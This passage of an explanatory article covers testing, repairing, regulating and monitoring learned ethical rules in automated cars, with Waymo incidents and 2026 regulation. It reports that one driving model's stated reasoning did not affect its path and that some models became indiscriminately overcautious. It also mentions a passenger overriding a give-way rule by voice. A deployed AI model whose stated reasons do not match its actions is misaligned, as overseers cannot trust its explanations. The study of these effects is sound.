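- *Active*: without it over the previous two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or direction would have been different. A green light is active if the car is moving because of it.
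- *Dormant*: it has no effect yet, but one realistic change within half a second would give it one. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb is an example.
- *Distractor*: it is visible but has no plausible way of affecting the car, like a van parked well out of the way.

A language model drafted the graphs and people corrected them. Of 3,189 graphs, 46% needed at least one correction, most often because the model had treated a distractor as a cause. An audit of 365 of the final questions found an error rate of 0.8%. Testers who use a language model to label causes will probably need human review too.

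Like the labels in Causal Agents, these labels describe what influenced the recorded car, which limits their use for ethical rules. If that car drove past a waiting woman without slowing, she is not labelled active, although under the give-way rule she should have influenced it. A model can therefore answer every question correctly without knowing who has priority.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would behave differently without a certain object. Chembu and colleagues gave them to ten driving models and three general vision-language models. The best model answered 70.6% correctly. Random guessing would score 45.8%, and four models did worse than that. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which may explain some of the lowest scores. On average, the general models scored 18 percentage points higher than the driving models.

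Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its path error was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so there could still be a moderate relationship. The correlation also compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a given model plans better in the scenes it understands.

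Altered scenes, for example with a red light instead of a green one, provide more direct evidence. Many models kept nearly the same path, while others overreacted. When Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' written reasoning with contradictory versions in one scene, the path planned by a model called Alpamayo-1.5 did not change. This shows that a model's stated reasons may have no effect on what it does, though one scene is not enough to tell how common this is.

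The same test works for a readable rule. The tester can switch off the give-way rule and run a scene with a waiting pedestrian. If the car still stops, some other part of the software is making it stop, so the rule doesn't fully explain the car's behaviour.

### Repairing a rule and testing it again

Rewording the rule is the simplest repair if a suitable predicate exists. The developer can replace "there is a painted crossing ahead" with "a pedestrian is waiting" and restore the condition about comfortable stopping. If the network behind *PedestrianWaiting* responds to paint, however, the new wording would only hide the fault.

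Adding data can correct the network. If the developer adds a copy of each of the 1,000 scenes that produced the paint rule, with the paint switched, the rule is right in exactly half of the 2,000 scenes, so training no longer favors it. Real improvements can be much smaller. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly removed stationary road users during training, the effect of deleting irrelevant ones fell only from 25.1% to 22.3% of the original error.

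**Restricting the rule** makes sense if it fails only in identifiable conditions, such as at night or in one town. The car then needs another rule for those conditions. Restricting the paint rule to painted crossings would not help, because it already applies only there, and its most dangerous error is ignoring people waiting to cross elsewhere.

**Dropping the rule** is the right choice if none of these repairs works. A hand-written rule can replace it, but the new rule's predicates need the same tests.

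A repair can also make a car more cautious without making it respond specifically to the causes of accidents. Oh and Lee trained vision-language models to consider how an accident could have been avoided before choosing an action. In ordinary videos without an accident, one model chose to stop or slow down in 61–69% of cases, depending on the training method, compared with 12–25% without this reasoning. Its decisions still depended no more on the cause of an accident than on irrelevant objects. A tester who looked only at how often the model braked for real hazards might have mistaken this extra caution for an improvement.

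The repaired rule needs fresh test cases, because results from a test set that was used to choose the repair are unreliable. Suppose the developer tries ten new wordings of the rule that each still fail in 5% of cases. If their results are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one wording passes all 40 cases in a test set.

The old cases are still useful for checking that the repair has not broken anything that worked before. The new cases should come from different drives and streets, and include irrelevant features that played no part in the repair. The tester should then rerun the full rule set, since a reworded rule may fire in new situations and conflict with rules that never fired alongside it before.

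## Deciding whether the evidence is enough and checking rules in service

After a repaired rule passes its new tests, someone has to decide whether the combined results justify putting it on the road. Engineers usually make that decision with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that link the two. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) points out that the developer has to show how each test report supports the claim, so the reports alone are not enough.

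Engineers call anything that would weaken or overturn the argument a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists incorrect assumptions, incomplete evidence and unforeseen interactions between systems among their sources. People who have built a safety case tend to look for support for it, so *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) repeats earlier advice to search for defeaters systematically.

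### A safety case for the give-way rule

Suppose a developer wants to use the give-way rule in one town, in daylight, on dry roads and at up to 40 km/h. The developer claims that the rule requires the right behaviour, and that the car behaves wrongly in at most 1% of relevant encounters, whoever is waiting. All the test results below are invented.

Lawyers and ethicists have to judge whether the rule demands the right thing, because passing tests cannot show this. The comfort limit is a possible defeater. A car travelling at 10 metres per second can stop for someone 20 metres away with firm but ordinary braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, but the rule lets the car drive on if the limit is 2 metres per second squared. The developer has to defend that limit or raise it. If the reviewers accept the limit, the rest of the claim depends on four tests.

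| What has to be true | Evidence | Upper bound on the error rate | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car gives way to people on foot | 3,000 road encounters, no failures | 0.15% | Reviewers overlooked the same people as the car |
| Crossing paint makes no difference | 500 pairs of edited images, no changes | 0.87% | The network responds to beacons or shopfronts instead |
| A lorry behind can stop in time | 450 track runs, no collisions | 0.97% | Drivers on real roads react more slowly |
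| The car gives way to wheelchair users | 40 road encounters, no failures | 10.4% | The network has learned to detect standing, not waiting |

Each bound has 98.75% confidence, so all four hold together with at least 95% confidence. The lorry test assumes the developer has already added a condition about the traffic behind, because the original rule fails when a heavy lorry follows too closely.

The evidence about wheelchair users is too weak, although the car has never failed to give way to one. Pooling the road encounters would hide the problem. If the car failed to give way to 10.4% of wheelchair users and to nobody else, it would still be right in about 99.86% of the 3,040 encounters.

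Developers can close some gaps by narrowing the claim. The claim here excludes night driving, for example, so the car doesn't operate at night. But developers can't close the gap for wheelchair users this way, because the car would still meet them at the kerb, and nobody would know how often it drove past them. This gap should therefore stop the release.

Closing the gap requires 437 clean encounters, or 397 more. At the rate we invented earlier, 40 encounters per million miles in town, the car would have to drive nearly 10 million miles. The developer could stage the encounters on a track, but 397 runs with the same five volunteers would not be independent. The tests would need to vary the people, wheelchairs, clothing and backgrounds. Until then, the car could drive with a trained person at the wheel who brakes if the car doesn't.

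Some cars also accept spoken instructions, which *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) treats as a source of new hazards. If a passenger can override the give-way rule by saying "keep going", the safety case has another defeater, and none of the four tests would reveal it.

### What the law asked for in December 2026

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, are expected to start bringing the shared text into national law.

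Neither was in force by early December. According to a United Nations notification (2026), Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. NHTSA explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country may incorporate all or part of the other version and must notify the forum if it cannot.

The global technical regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system (organised procedures for finding and controlling risks), test the car virtually, on a track and on real roads, and submit a safety case (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The British government describes similar requirements in Regulation No. 185, including an evaluation of the test methods. Both regulations also require monitoring after release. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the regulations rely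 more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

Under Regulation No. 185, an automated car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Proposed guidance lets manufacturers choose how to apply this standard, for example by modelling a reference driver or listing the behaviour expected of one (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). The guidance doesn't recommend one method over another, but manufacturers must explain their choice. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected to the same standard in the draft technical regulation because it lacks objective criteria for measuring equivalence. It also warned that, without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

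That criticism matters for an ethical rule because the rule's safety case depends on choices the developer could make in its own favor, such as which pedestrians to count separately. In the example, a developer who reported only the 3,040 pooled encounters would appear to have excellent evidence. An outside assessor should therefore be able to question the list of groups as well as the results.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation closed on 9 September and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that tracks Parliament, expects the full regulatory framework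 in late 2027.

Several of the draft principles apply to the give-way rule. Cars should follow the Highway Code, interact safely with vulnerable road users and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The last requirement is a good legal reason to count wheelchair users separately.

Under another principle, data from human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. The wording covers data used to judge whether a car is safe, but it is less clear whether it covers data used to train the car. If it did, a developer could not learn a rule from unfiltered traffic recordings. In Esterle and colleagues' recordings, for example, about a quarter of the lane changes broke their formal safe-distance rule.

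ISO 39003, published in 2023, deals with ethics more directly. It gives manufacturers guidance on ethical questions to consider when designing how a car makes decisions, but it does not prescribe a technical method or specify what the decisions should be. It applies to cars that can drive themselves everywhere, whereas today's robotaxis are limited to particular areas. Germany's Road Traffic Act is more specific about outcomes. Since 2021, it has prohibited a driverless car's software from weighing lives by personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another.

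None of these rules requires developers to validate learned ethical rules specifically. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research at Warwick, describes the UN regulation as "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A manufacturer has to show that its car behaves safely, whether the car's rules came from engineers or from data. Developers get no special credit under the British principles for a rule that people can read, because the principles don't cover explainability, which the government prefers to deal with elsewhere.

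According to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an automated driving system cannot rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. A developer could therefore learn the give-way rule beforehand, test it and install it unchanged, but the car could not rewrite it after each day's traffic. This restriction is sensible because the earlier test results might not hold for a rewritten rule.

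### Waymo's crash record and its failures in rare situations

Waymo reports that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles (Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. An independent study of about 50 million miles found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)).

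On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them driving into such zones.

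*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a Waymo statement that the incidents at the Highway 101 closure involved no injuries or collisions. They therefore don't change the injury crash figure, however dangerous they were for the workers. Even if one had injured somebody, the total would have risen from about 185 to 186, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

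A similar problem occurred with school buses. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA covering 3,067 cars whose software could let them drive past a stopped school bus. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had updated the software.

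No learned ethical rule is named as the cause in these accounts. The cars may have misread the cones or the bus, lacked an exception to a rule, or failed in some other way. But the events show why good average performance cannot validate a rule for a rare situation. To find out how well a car handles school buses, testers need to know how many stopped buses it encountered and how many it passed illegally.

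Both problems also came back after an attempted repair. A repair that still fails in 5% of construction closures has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent test closures, so a short series of successes is weak evidence that a repair worked.

California's response resembles narrowing the claim in a safety case, because it withdrew permission to drive on freeways but not on other roads. Waymo went further and paused freeway rides in every market (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Narrowing the claim works for freeways because a car can avoid them, but school buses are harder to avoid unless the car doesn't drive when and where children travel to school.

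### Monitoring a rule after release

A developer can't detect problems like these from crash reports alone, so the car should record each time a rule fires. For the give-way rule, the log should include the values of the predicates, what the car did, and the versions of the software and map. It should also include near misses, such as a pedestrian stepping back from the car, and overrides, in which a passenger, a remote assistant or another part of the software prevented the car from giving way.

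A log of the rule's firings does not show when the rule should have fired but didn't. To find these cases, reviewers have to watch a random sample of encounters in which someone was near the kerb and the rule did not fire. They should choose some of the sample from raw video, because searching the car's own list of detected pedestrians would leave out anyone the car failed to detect.

A sudden change in how often a rule fires can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. Suppose the give-way rule normally fires 4,000 times per million miles in town, and the fleet drives 100,000 such miles a week, so the developer expects 400 firings a week. If firings are independent, the standard deviation is √400 = 20, so a week with 340 is three standard deviations below normal and needs an explanation. New software may be missing pedestrians, or rain may have kept people at home. Comparing the count with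 that of cars still running the old software on the same streets would help distinguish these causes.

Rare groups again take longer to monitor. If 40 of those 4,000 firings involve wheelchair users, the developer expects four a week, and a week with none will happen by chance about once a year. Suppose an update makes the car miss half of all wheelchair users. Over nine weeks the expected number falls from 36 to 18, a drop of exactly three standard deviations, so the alarm has only about an even chance of going off in that time. Monitoring therefore can't replace testing the update on wheelchair users before release.

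More sensitive alarms would detect the fault sooner but give more false warnings. Even if each rule crosses its threshold by chance only once in 700 weeks, a set of 124 rules, like FLoRA's, will produce a false alarm about every six weeks. The developer needs enough staff to investigate the alarms, or people will start to ignore them.

Some changes should trigger new tests even if the firing rate stays the same:

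- **Perception:** After an update to the camera software, the evidence about *PedestrianWaiting* no longer applies. The developer can run the new software on stored recordings of old encounters to see whether the rule still fires. Some of the recordings should be ones that nobody used to develop the update.
- **Maps:** If the rule uses the map to locate crossings and kerbs, a map error can stop it from firing. The developer should test the streets that changed.
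- **Region:** A new city can have different laws, customs and street furniture. The legal review and the road tests both have to be repeated there.

A proof that the written rule does not mention paint remains valid after all three changes unless someone edits the rule. Recording which software, map and region each piece of evidence depends on helps the developer see which parts of the safety case an update invalidates. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) similarly proposes developing the safety argument alongside the car throughout its life.

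The global technical regulation includes several levels of reporting after release. In the draft that Consumer Reports reviewed, manufacturers would promptly notify regulators of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report periodically on wider trends. Consumer Reports also wanted them to disclose how many miles the cars drove themselves, because crash counts mean little without the distance driven. For an ethical rule, regulators would also need to know how many times the rule was triggered. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational.

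### Better than average, or as good as a careful driver?

People disagree about how safe an automated car has to be. The Law Commissions of Britain considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to their consultation agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. The government has chosen the competent and careful driver as the standard in its draft principles, partly because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted.

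The best argument for the average standard is that it could prevent many injuries. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 310 more injury crashes than its cars per 100 million miles. Keeping such cars off the road until they stop making avoidable mistakes would mean accepting those crashes in the meantime.

But the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the new risks. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 pedestrians a year, 20 of them in wheelchairs, and automated cars would injure 200, including 40 in wheelchairs. Injuries would fall by 80% overall but double for wheelchair users. The cars would still meet the average standard, even if the increase came from a missing predicate that the developer could have added.

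A standard that forbids every failure a careful driver would avoid is too strict. No finite number of tests can show that a failure will never happen, and careful drivers also make mistakes. Taken literally, the standard would keep every automated car off the road, including ones that would save many lives.

It is more reasonable to apply the careful-driver standard to types of situation than to single events. A car would have to do about as well as a careful driver around school buses, construction closures and wheelchair users, and a good record elsewhere could not make up for failing in one of these situations. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes such a scenario-by-scenario comparison, but notes that working out which collisions a competent driver would prevent is still a research problem. For very rare situations, there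 may never be enough cases for this comparison, so the car needs a cautious default.

The British government decided against a numerical target because early deployments will be too small to provide enough data and collision statistics arrive only after the cars are on the road. It prefers to assess behaviour, which suits ethical rules because a car that passes a stopped school bus has behaved badly even if no child was there. But assessors still need to decide how often a car may fail, and the "careful and competent" standard does not specify a rate.

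One way to get a number is to test human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. A tester could put a group of such drivers through the same staged encounters as the car. The 1% limit in the give-way rule's safety case would be too lenient if they failed to give way in two of 400 encounters (0.5%), and stricter than the standard requires if they failed in 12 (3%). However, the drivers would probably be more careful than usual because they would know that someone was watching.
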